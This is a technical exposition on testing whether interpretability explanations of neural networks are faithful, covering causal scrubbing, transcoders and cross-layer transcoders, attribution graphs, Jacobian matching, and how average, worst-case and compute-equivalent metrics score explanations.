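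Three other first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All copies of a token look the same to a first-layer head, so the result is nearly the same as attending to the current token alone. But the positions of the copies differ from text to text, so an attention pattern from another text puts attention on the wrong positions. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head alone gave the highest score, 91%, but made the hypothesis vaguer. In the last version, the three heads behave as if they attended only to the current token, and this more specific claim lowered the score by five points.

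Chan and colleagues recovered three of those points, bringing the score to 89%, by accounting for a rough list of cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. After the word "a", for instance, it tends to attend two tokens back.

In every row of the table, the combined score is within about two points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. If this pattern held more widely, an explanation with ten claims that each scored 97% would score about 74% overall. That would help explain why detailed explanations do badly under causal scrubbing even when each step is nearly right.

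The 86% is also mostly evidence about which paths carry information, because most of these hypotheses don't specify what the information is. Every node in their interpretations passes on the full value it receives. The experiments are therefore close to ordinary resample ablation of paths, and the parenthesis study is the better test of claims about features.

The low score for the standard account didn't surprise the team. They had asked some of the researchers behind that account to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly right.

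### False hypotheses that pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that a false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. Ignoring part of a network usually hurts its performance, but sometimes it helps, and the gain can offset a loss elsewhere. Suppose the induction heads add 10 to the correct token's logit, some inhibitory heads subtract 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction heads accounts for the total of 10 exactly but misses the other two mechanisms.

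A hypothesis can add information that the network lacks. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that must predict a bit it cannot compute. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the network outputs "I don't know" for 0 points. The false hypothesis is that the network answers every hard question correctly.

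When the reference is a hard question whose answer is 1, under this hypothesis, we can use the network's output on any easy question where it guessed 1. Half of the replacements are of this kind, so the network is now scored as answering half of the hard questions, always correctly. Its average rises from 0.25 points per question to about 2.6. A researcher would notice a jump this large, but a smaller one could offset a real failure and leave the score near 100%.

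Something similar happened in the parenthesis study when Chan and colleagues made the position-by-position hypothesis more specific. They split the horizon head's input at each position into four terms and drew them from separate inputs. The score should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose from 77% to 84% because mixing terms from different strings diluted the misleading signs of imbalance. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

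The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add detail to a hypothesis, for example by requiring that the four terms come from the same string. If the addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis omitted something important. In this case the adversary would bring the score back to 77%. The remedy is incomplete because nobody knew how to combine two hypotheses that represent the network as incompatible graphs.

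Chan and colleagues call the freedom to redraw the graph one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. Researchers need this freedom for ordinary purposes such as splitting a sum into terms, but the rule requires only that the new graph give the same result on every input. If a network runs the chain, we may redraw it as the tree, test the hypothesis that it runs the tree, and get a score of 100%. Dropping the translation rule of an alignment map therefore doesn't close the loophole, because redrawing the graph can have the same effect.

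Other limits come from the data. If two features always occur together in D, the method can't distinguish which of them a component detects, and strong correlation causes nearly as much trouble. The first parenthesis hypothesis scored 88% with a slightly wrong feature, and the score didn't reveal the error. The method also needs other inputs with exactly the same value of a feature. For a continuous quantity there may be none, and a close value doesn't count. Redwood Research admits that it is inconsistent to require exact matches for each swap while tolerating an imperfect overall score.

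Critics have also objected that the result is a single average. *Interpretability science*, a blog post, argues that effects on different inputs can cancel out in the average. For example, a scrubbed network could make as many mistakes as the original but on entirely different inputs, and still score 100%. The post adds that one number is hard to interpret without a reference point and some idea of how much it varies. Chan and colleagues had considered comparing the full spread of results, but decided against it because a hypothesis would then also have to explain random noise in the network's behaviour.

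### Compared with interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should preserve the network's behaviour if the explanation is correct. A test based on interchange interventions also makes swaps that change a value, and compares the network's output with what the explanation predicts for the new value.

Causal scrubbing therefore misses some errors. Suppose one place in a network holds a value that is multiplied by zero before it reaches the output. We hypothesize that this place carries max(a, b), that another place carries the maximum of all four numbers, and that the output is the larger of the two. Causal scrubbing gives this hypothesis a score of 100%, because swapping the idle value never changes the output. But if we run the network on 3, 7, 5, 2 and copy a 9 into the idle place, the hypothesis implies an output of 9, while the network still returns 7.

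Researchers can partly make up for this by also scoring a hypothesis that leaves the component out. Chan and colleagues did so for the early head that was supposed to supply the proportions for the count test. The hypothesis scored 88% with the head in its claimed role and 84% with the head's contribution replaced at random, so only four points of the 88% were evidence for that part of the explanation.

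Causal scrubbing tests the whole explanation at once, including the claim that everything left out is irrelevant. A typical interchange intervention doesn't test that claim, because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Causal scrubbing also works on a tree, so it can give one component different values on different paths and test claims about paths that a swap of the whole component would miss. A commenter who compared the two approaches in detail found cases where they disagree, but was unsure how often this would matter in practice.

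### Later use

Few researchers have adopted the full method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, wrote in a later review that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He still considered the metric the most reasonable one available. He thought others avoided it because it is awkward to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field care little about checking faithfulness. In another comment, a member of the team admitted to being "pretty confused" about what the scores mean.

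Alexandre Variengien, who had helped to find the indirect-object circuit, applied causal scrubbing to it at Redwood Research. He kept every MLP and resampled the attention heads outside the circuit. Shlegeris called the team's results on this task mediocre.

The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm visits a component once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. An interpretation with ten fully connected layers of three nodes each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths.

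The method has done better on very small networks. One commenter used a version of it to check the published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, and reported that it held up quite well. Others used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, one of the automatic search methods that Geng and colleagues compared. ACDC keeps the resampling, but it looks for the connections that matter for a task and doesn't require a hypothesis about what they carry.

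Shlegeris went further and argued that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model, and that nobody will. The low scores only weakly support such a broad conclusion, because they come from a handful of explanations, on scales with different zero points, and small errors multiply when the method tests many claims together. But even the standard account of induction, which was simple, widely accepted and about a very small model, recovered barely a third of the effect it was supposed to explain.

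## Replacement models: when trained substitutes stand in for the original parts

Causal scrubbing tests hypotheses that people have written down, and its results suggest that these hypotheses leave a lot out. Another approach is to train more readable components to imitate parts of the network, then study how these substitutes work together. Researchers can do this even for behaviours that nobody has a hypothesis about. The risk is that a substitute can imitate the original well and still work differently.

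### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer while using only a few features at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as a wider MLP:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

TC(x) = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the original layer's input, and z lists the activations of the transcoder's features. Each feature has an encoder, the row of W₁ that determines how active it is, and a decoder, the column of W₂ that it adds to the output. Training minimises

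‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the layer's. The second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Transcoders grew out of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have the same form but reconstruct the activations they take as input. An SAE describes what a network represents at one point, while a transcoder also implies a claim about how a layer computes its output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, admits that he underappreciated how radical the change from SAEs to transcoders was. If an SAE's features are readable and add up to the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain, but a transcoder can meet the same standard and still get the computation wrong.

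The advantage of transcoders is that they make connections between layers easy to calculate. If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct contribution to j at the same token is

zᵢ × (decoder of i · encoder of j).

The first factor depends on the input, while the second depends only on the weights and so describes the connection for every input. The same calculation shows which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could tell that it responds to Polish and similar surnames without looking at any text.

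Transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test on a transformer whose MLP outputs are, by design, sums of a few known vectors. The transcoder's decoders were 52.6% more similar to the true vectors than the SAE's were, but this relative gain doesn't show how close they came.

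### Replacing every MLP at once

With a transcoder for each layer, we can replace all of a model's MLPs and run the result, which is called a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built one at the AI company Anthropic with a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer, as usual, but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a(k) lists the feature activations in layer k and D(k→m) holds their decoders for layer m, the imitation of layer m's output is

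D(1→m) a(1) + D(2→m) a(2) + … + D(m→m) a(m).

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to shorten explanations. Language models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new copy of it in each. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the per-layer version had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, where the cross-layer version had a single stage.

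Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The small model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

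When the best transcoder replaced every MLP in the small model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Even so, the replacement matches the original much less closely than an 11.5% error might suggest, because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs, unlike any in the transcoder's training data, and the mistakes build up.

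Image models may tolerate such replacement better. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The new images kept the composition, object placement and style of the originals, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This is evidence only of fairly loose behavioural agreement, though *DifFRACT* concludes from it that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis.

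### The local replacement model

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a different construction, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens. They then replace the MLPs with transcoder features, fix every attention pattern and normalisation factor at its recorded value, and add an error term to each layer's output:

error = original MLP output − transcoder's output.

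The local replacement model now matches the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction with ordinary transcoders, explains that this is because the error terms are specific to the input.

Suppose a layer computes |x| and its transcoder computes 0.9 ReLU(x). On a prompt where x is 2, the layer gives 2 and the transcoder gives 1.8, so the local replacement adds an error term of 0.2 to match the layer. Holding that term fixed, if we change x to 3, the layer gives 3 and the replacement gives 2.7 + 0.2 = 2.9, which is close. If we change x to −1, the layer gives 1 but the replacement gives only 0 + 0.2 = 0.2.

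The exact match on the original prompt is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder that always outputs zero would match just as well, because the error term would contain the whole output. Ameisen and colleagues say that the match does not guarantee the same mechanisms. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge elsewhere.

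The construction makes influence simple to trace. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph and remove the less important parts. For the prompt "36+59=" in Haiku, the graph has one pathway for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

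Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain how they form. For example, given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why an attention head attended to it. The standard account of induction heads does address that question, although it scored poorly under causal scrubbing.

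### How much of a graph is error

An error term feeds into the features and outputs after it, but the graph doesn't show what produced it. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

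Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error term. The completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
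| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types explain individual steps about equally well. The cross-layer version does much better over whole paths, partly because its paths are shorter. That is a real improvement only if the original model's paths are short too.

On unusual prompts, error terms can dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt full of scrambled capitals and misspellings, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. This failure matters for anyone who wants to use these graphs to check safety.

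### Changing a feature and comparing the effects

A local replacement model agrees with the original by construction, so its mechanism needs a separate test. Ameisen and colleagues tested agreement under intervention by changing activations in both models and comparing the downstream effects.

In a test on 20 prompts, researchers ablated each feature in the original model and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large.

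Another test compared the whole change in activations in the two models. One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even if we rescale one change to fit the other as well as possible, a cosine of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the other's squared size unexplained. The match got much worse over further layers, particularly in the size of the changes, and larger transcoders seemed slightly less faithful. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results.

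The case studies look better than these figures, but their tests are easier to pass. The researchers usually changed groups of related features together and reported results for the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero did too little. Direct effects are almost certain to appear, since with fixed attention they follow from the same weights that produced the graph. If a graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will reduce B nearly automatically, so only the effect on C is a real test. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

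### What the error terms contain

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a lot of structure in the errors of SAEs, which makes the errors harder to justify ignoring than random noise would be. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so making them bigger may not be enough. Engels and colleagues suggest that the part of the error they couldn't predict linearly may be fundamentally different from the rest. A better way of choosing features for each input barely reduced this part, while using the SAE outputs of earlier layers helped more.

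Errors can also carry information that a circuit needs. Researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which must agree with "girls". They used SAEs to describe the model's activations. When they replaced the errors at the last word with averages in all but the final layers, the circuit's faithfulness score fell to 0.13. Restoring 25 features around layer 18 to their original values brought it back to between 0.75 and 0.85. So the earlier errors seem to contain much of what the model uses to compute those later features. The experiment doesn't show whether they contain features the SAEs missed, partly finished computations, or something less interesting, such as whatever keeps the activations within their usual range.

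A local replacement model also holds error terms constant, although they change in the original model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) isolates this problem by giving the later features exactly the values they take in the real network after an intervention, while keeping the error from before it. The predicted effect was still wrong. Updating the error as well made the prediction match the network's logits almost perfectly. A graph could therefore be right about every feature and still mispredict an intervention.

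### A transcoder that memorises what its layer did not

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder gets the mechanism wrong although the true one is easy to learn. The original layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most of the training inputs are random, with each number either zero or drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. When trained on these inputs alone, the transcoder learns almost exactly the two ReLU features per number that we would expect from the formula.

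Olah then made a fixed fraction of the inputs identical copies of one point:

p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]

With copies making up only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a new feature, which adds

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. It is active on p and produces p. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. It would be correct if the original layer had memorised p, but the layer treats p like any other input.

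The sparsity penalty favors the datapoint feature because it can handle p alone, while the faithful solution needs three active features, one for each 1 in p. The three ordinary features remain, but they have shifted so that they stay off when the input is p.

We can make a simplified version by hand for the first three numbers. We set λ = 1 and b = 2, so the datapoint feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). We then change the ordinary feature for x₁ from ReLU(x₁) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and change the features for x₂ and x₃ in the same way.

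| Input | Original layer | Transcoder | Active features, original | Active features, transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

If the first two inputs are common and the third is rare, this transcoder scores well on both accuracy and sparsity. Olah's trained version is less crude, but training rewards the same behaviour. He found that datapoint features appear when the frequency of the repeated point, multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, is high enough. Real training text contains plenty of repetition, such as licences and famous quotations, so these conditions are not unusual.

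### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table that shows how much each output changes when we make a small change to each input. Near p, the first three outputs of the original layer each depend only on their own input. In our simplified transcoder, only the datapoint feature is active there, and it ties all three together:

| Change in | Original: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Transcoder: x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
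| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original layer and the transcoder produce the same outputs at p but compute them differently. If we raise x₂ from 1 to 1.1, only y₂ rises in the original layer, while all three outputs rise to 1.1 in the transcoder.

Jacobian matching adds the squared differences between the two tables to the training penalty. Here the penalty at p is 6, 1 for each zero that the transcoder turns into a 1. Calculating full Jacobians for a large layer would take too much computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. In his experiment, this removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly shifted.

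It works because the Jacobian of a single ReLU layer is a sum with one term for each active neuron, made from that neuron's input and output weights. Reordering the neurons leaves this sum unchanged, as does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, so the Jacobian describes what the weights do regardless of how they are written down.

This doesn't extend to several layers. A Jacobian describes how a function behaves near a point, so two programs that compute the same function have the same Jacobian wherever it exists. For example, the tree and the chain for finding the largest of four numbers would match in a Jacobian test on every input without ties.

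Olah also warns that a transcoder can learn features with large weights and very negative biases, which strongly affect the Jacobian while barely being active. His choice of sparsity penalty reduces this problem. Aiming for a perfect match may also be a mistake if the original layer uses superposition. When a feature is spread over ten neurons, he expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons represent. A transcoder presumably shouldn't reproduce the small ones. He asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shown at a lab meeting.

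### Jacobians of trained transcoders

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that the transcoder's Jacobian in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Nearly all of that similarity came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both closely resemble those of a single neuron in the original MLP. The remaining features together reached about 0.05.

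The other features were also less stable. When the researchers trained two transcoders of 32,000 features that differed only in their random starting weights, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. When each had a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both. The network is unlikely to use a feature that depends on the transcoder's starting weights.

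The Jacobian figures are harder to interpret because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons, so the measure favours features that copy neurons. If Olah is right about superposition, even an ideal transcoder would score below 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only small changes to the input, not larger interventions. Their most useful comparison may be with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and applies one trained linear correction to the output. This replacement predicted the original model's outputs better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. So some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour. Transcoders did find some readable features that no single neuron matched, such as detectors for particular two-word phrases, but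 Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents them.

### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

Olah thought that having to reproduce the network's state after a single layer limits how far each transcoder can differ from the original network's computation. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another's memory after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because, although it still has to match every layer's output, it can produce a late output from early features without using anything in between.

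*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this happening in a model whose mechanism is known. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

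If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The same goes for g and h with c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The model needs two steps, and it can't give the answer without the neuron in the second layer.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false. This transcoder therefore represents the answer as determined directly by the inputs, with the intermediate values as a side effect. Per-layer transcoders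 trained on the same model got the second step right, because the second-layer transcoder computed the answer from e, f, g and h.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because an account with both steps needs an active feature in each layer when the answer is true, while the lookup table needs only one in total. Having that feature write to a second layer adds little to the penalty, which usually depends on the length of all the feature's decoders joined into one long vector. Two decoders of length 1 have a joint length of √2, or about 1.41, while the decoder lengths of two separate features would add up to 2. For N layers, the totals are √N and N.

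The researchers also looked for signs of this in real language models. They trained both types of transcoder on GPT-2 small in the same way. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the per-layer version, active features were spread roughly evenly across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced which layers contributed to the model's top prediction. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions came from layers throughout the model, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all came from the first two layers.

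The researchers studied one prediction in detail, the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these made the model write "selling" instead. The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence invented by the researchers. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. The researchers found no matching features in the cross-layer graph.

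This is good evidence that the cross-layer graph left out something the model can use. It doesn't prove that the per-layer explanation is right, since the researchers concede that the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. The spread of contributions is also ambiguous, because cross-layer transcoders are supposed to merge repeated copies of a feature into the earliest one. Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence from two other cross-layer transcoders is ambiguous in the same way. They found that the features writing most heavily to later layers were the least like any single neuron, and took this as a preliminary sign of unfaithfulness, but a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers might not resemble a single neuron either.

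The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalise each decoder separately, so that writing to more layers increases the penalty, but they had not tried it. A commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

### Whether behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is enough

When the researchers posted the work on a forum, one commenter wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder gives the wrong output. The commenter thought faithfulness was about generalising to unfamiliar inputs, and the demonstration had used only the 16 training inputs. The commenter suggested trying numbers other than 1 and −1.

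We can do this for a hand-written version of the shortcut, which has one feature for each of the four inputs with a true answer, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) for (1, −1, 1, −1), and adds the four features together. The sum equals i on all 16 inputs. On the input (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), the original model's e is 2 and the other three neurons are 0, so i is 1. All four shortcut features are 0, so the shortcut gives 0, and in this case its wrong mechanism leads to a wrong prediction.

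One of the researchers liked such a test but did not accept it as a definition. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same answer for every input, familiar or not, but compute it differently. The commenter replied that any definition was fine, but that they only cared about unfaithfulness if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

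The researcher is right about the concept, for the same reason that the tree and the chain are different programs. The difference matters when somebody edits the model. The cross-layer account of the Boolean model implies that deleting the second layer's access to e, f, g and h would do no harm, but that deletion makes the real model answer false whenever the correct answer is true.

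## How much approximation an explanation may contain

The forum post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes Olah's hope of turning trained networks into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. In a comment that year, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant producing identical outputs or only capturing the important elements. He doubted that identical outputs were possible, because networks work with continuous quantities and readable code works with discrete ones.

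Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, replied that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Matching outputs to the last digit is nearly impossible, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Even regrouping a sum can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Goh's working standard was that the interpretable network could replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". Under that standard, researchers could round weights, or delete weights that don't affect accuracy. But he and his colleagues were not interested in "interpretable approximations of the original network". He didn't see continuous quantities as an obstacle, since people can understand numerical programs too.

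Explanations of language models have generally not met this standard. For example, when Anthropic's researchers replaced every MLP in a small model with transcoders, the top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test tokens. But the standard is lax in one respect, because accuracy is an average.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose a network and its replacement each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Their accuracy is equal whether they fail on the same 100 questions or have no failures in common and therefore disagree on 200.

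An explanation can also be too accurate, giving the right answer where the model makes a mistake. An algorithm that crosses out repeated names is right on every indirect-object prompt, so it agrees with GPT-2 small only on the 99.3% that the model gets right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses a score that would reveal this, because it compares a circuit's answers with the model's answers instead of the correct ones and reports agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The algorithm would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

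Such mismatches matter less if people deploy the replacement, as Filan suggested. If they keep the original network, they may most want its mistakes explained.

### What an average hides

Loss is more informative than accuracy because it takes the model's confidence into account, but researchers usually average it too. They then often turn the average into a normalised score. Suppose the model has a loss of 3.0, an ablated model has a loss of 10.0, and the explanation has a loss of 3.35. The score is

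(10.0 − 3.35) / (10.0 − 3.0) = 95%.

A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 3.35 to about 3.5%. So an explanation that scores 95% gives the right token roughly 30% less probability than the model does. If a gentler ablation had produced a loss of 5.0, the same explanation would have scored 82.5%.

Now take an explanation that matches the model except on one input in a thousand, where its loss is 10. If the model's loss is 3.0 on every input, the explanation's average loss is

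0.999 × 3.0 + 0.001 × 10.0 = 3.007,

which gives a score of 99.9%. On the inputs where it fails, it does no better than the ablated model.

The table compares these two explanations with two others.

| Explanation's loss relative to the model's | Score | Inputs that differ by 1 or more | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 higher on every input | 95% | 0% | 0.35 |
| 7 higher on one input in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 7 |
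| 0.007 higher on every input | 99.9% | 0% | 0.007 |
| 2 higher on half the inputs, 2 lower on the rest | 100% | 100% | 2 |

If we require an average loss of at most 3.1, we reject only the explanation in the top row. If we allow up to 1% of inputs to differ by 1 or more, we reject only the one in the bottom row, whose errors cancel in the average. If no input may differ by more than 0.5, we reject that one and the explanation with rare large errors.

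*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers should report worst-case performance as well as averages. It uses the KL divergence to measure how far a circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, and examines the inputs where the divergence is largest. A circuit might fail on sentences that mention romantic objects but still have a good average if the test contains few of them. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the earlier paper found that circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples.

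*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* also gives a formula for how many inputs a test needs to bound a percentile of the error. The basic reasoning is that if an explanation fails on 1% of inputs, a random sample of n inputs misses every failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. If it fails on one input in a thousand, getting below 5% takes 2,995 inputs, and a test on 100 prompts would miss every failure about 90% of the time. Even a very large sample bounds only a percentile. Bounding the true maximum requires a proof, which so far is practical only for very small networks.

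Wu and colleagues also give a good argument against judging an explanation by single inputs. They compare a circuit and the full model to two curves, which can cross at one point and be far apart elsewhere. A poor circuit may match the model on one prompt by coincidence, and adding the right edges can make the match on that prompt worse while improving it overall. This is a reason to test many inputs before drawing conclusions about the algorithm, but failure on a whole recognisable class of inputs still counts against an explanation.

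### The worst case over interventions

Researchers can look for the worst intervention as well as the worst input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 simple pieces that are active at least occasionally. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each token, on average 205 of them. If the predictions are right, removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, should not change the output.

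An optimiser searched for the most damaging combination. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It reached 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The reported worst case therefore depends heavily on how long the search runs.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. One reason to agree is that an optimiser can combine thousands of tiny errors in a way that would never arise by chance. A failure found that way is weaker evidence against an explanation than a failure on an ordinary prompt, but it still matters if the explanation is supposed to hold for every combination of removals.

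### Lost performance as training compute

Goh later co-authored *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a different scale for approximation. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations at one layer. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, they scored 98.2% relative to zero ablation. Gao and colleagues considered this score misleading, because setting the whole residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score well.

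They instead asked how much computation it would take to train a language model to the loss that GPT-4 has with the substitute in place, and found that it was 10% of what it took to train GPT-4. Both figures describe the same autoencoder.

The conversion needs a curve that relates loss to training compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which uses the method to measure the harm from repeated training data, fitted this one to its own models:

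L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and 2.365 is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows without limit. Solving for C at two losses and dividing gives

equivalent compute = ((model's loss − 2.365) / (explanation's loss − 2.365))^(1/0.317).

The next table gives this formula's scores for our two earlier examples and for a better model whose explanation also raises the loss by 0.35. The scores again assume an ablated loss of 10.

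| Model's loss | Explanation's loss | Score | Equivalent compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 3.35 | 95% | 25% |
| 3.0 | 3.007 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 2.5 | 2.85 | 95% | 2% |

Lowering the loss by the same amount takes far more compute for the better model, because its loss is already nearer the floor, the lowest loss achievable. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explains that equal gaps in loss correspond to unequal gaps in compute, depending on the difficulty of the data and the size of the model. It leaves the floor out of its curve so that every positive loss has a compute equivalent. Researchers who treat the floor differently can therefore get different percentages from the same losses.

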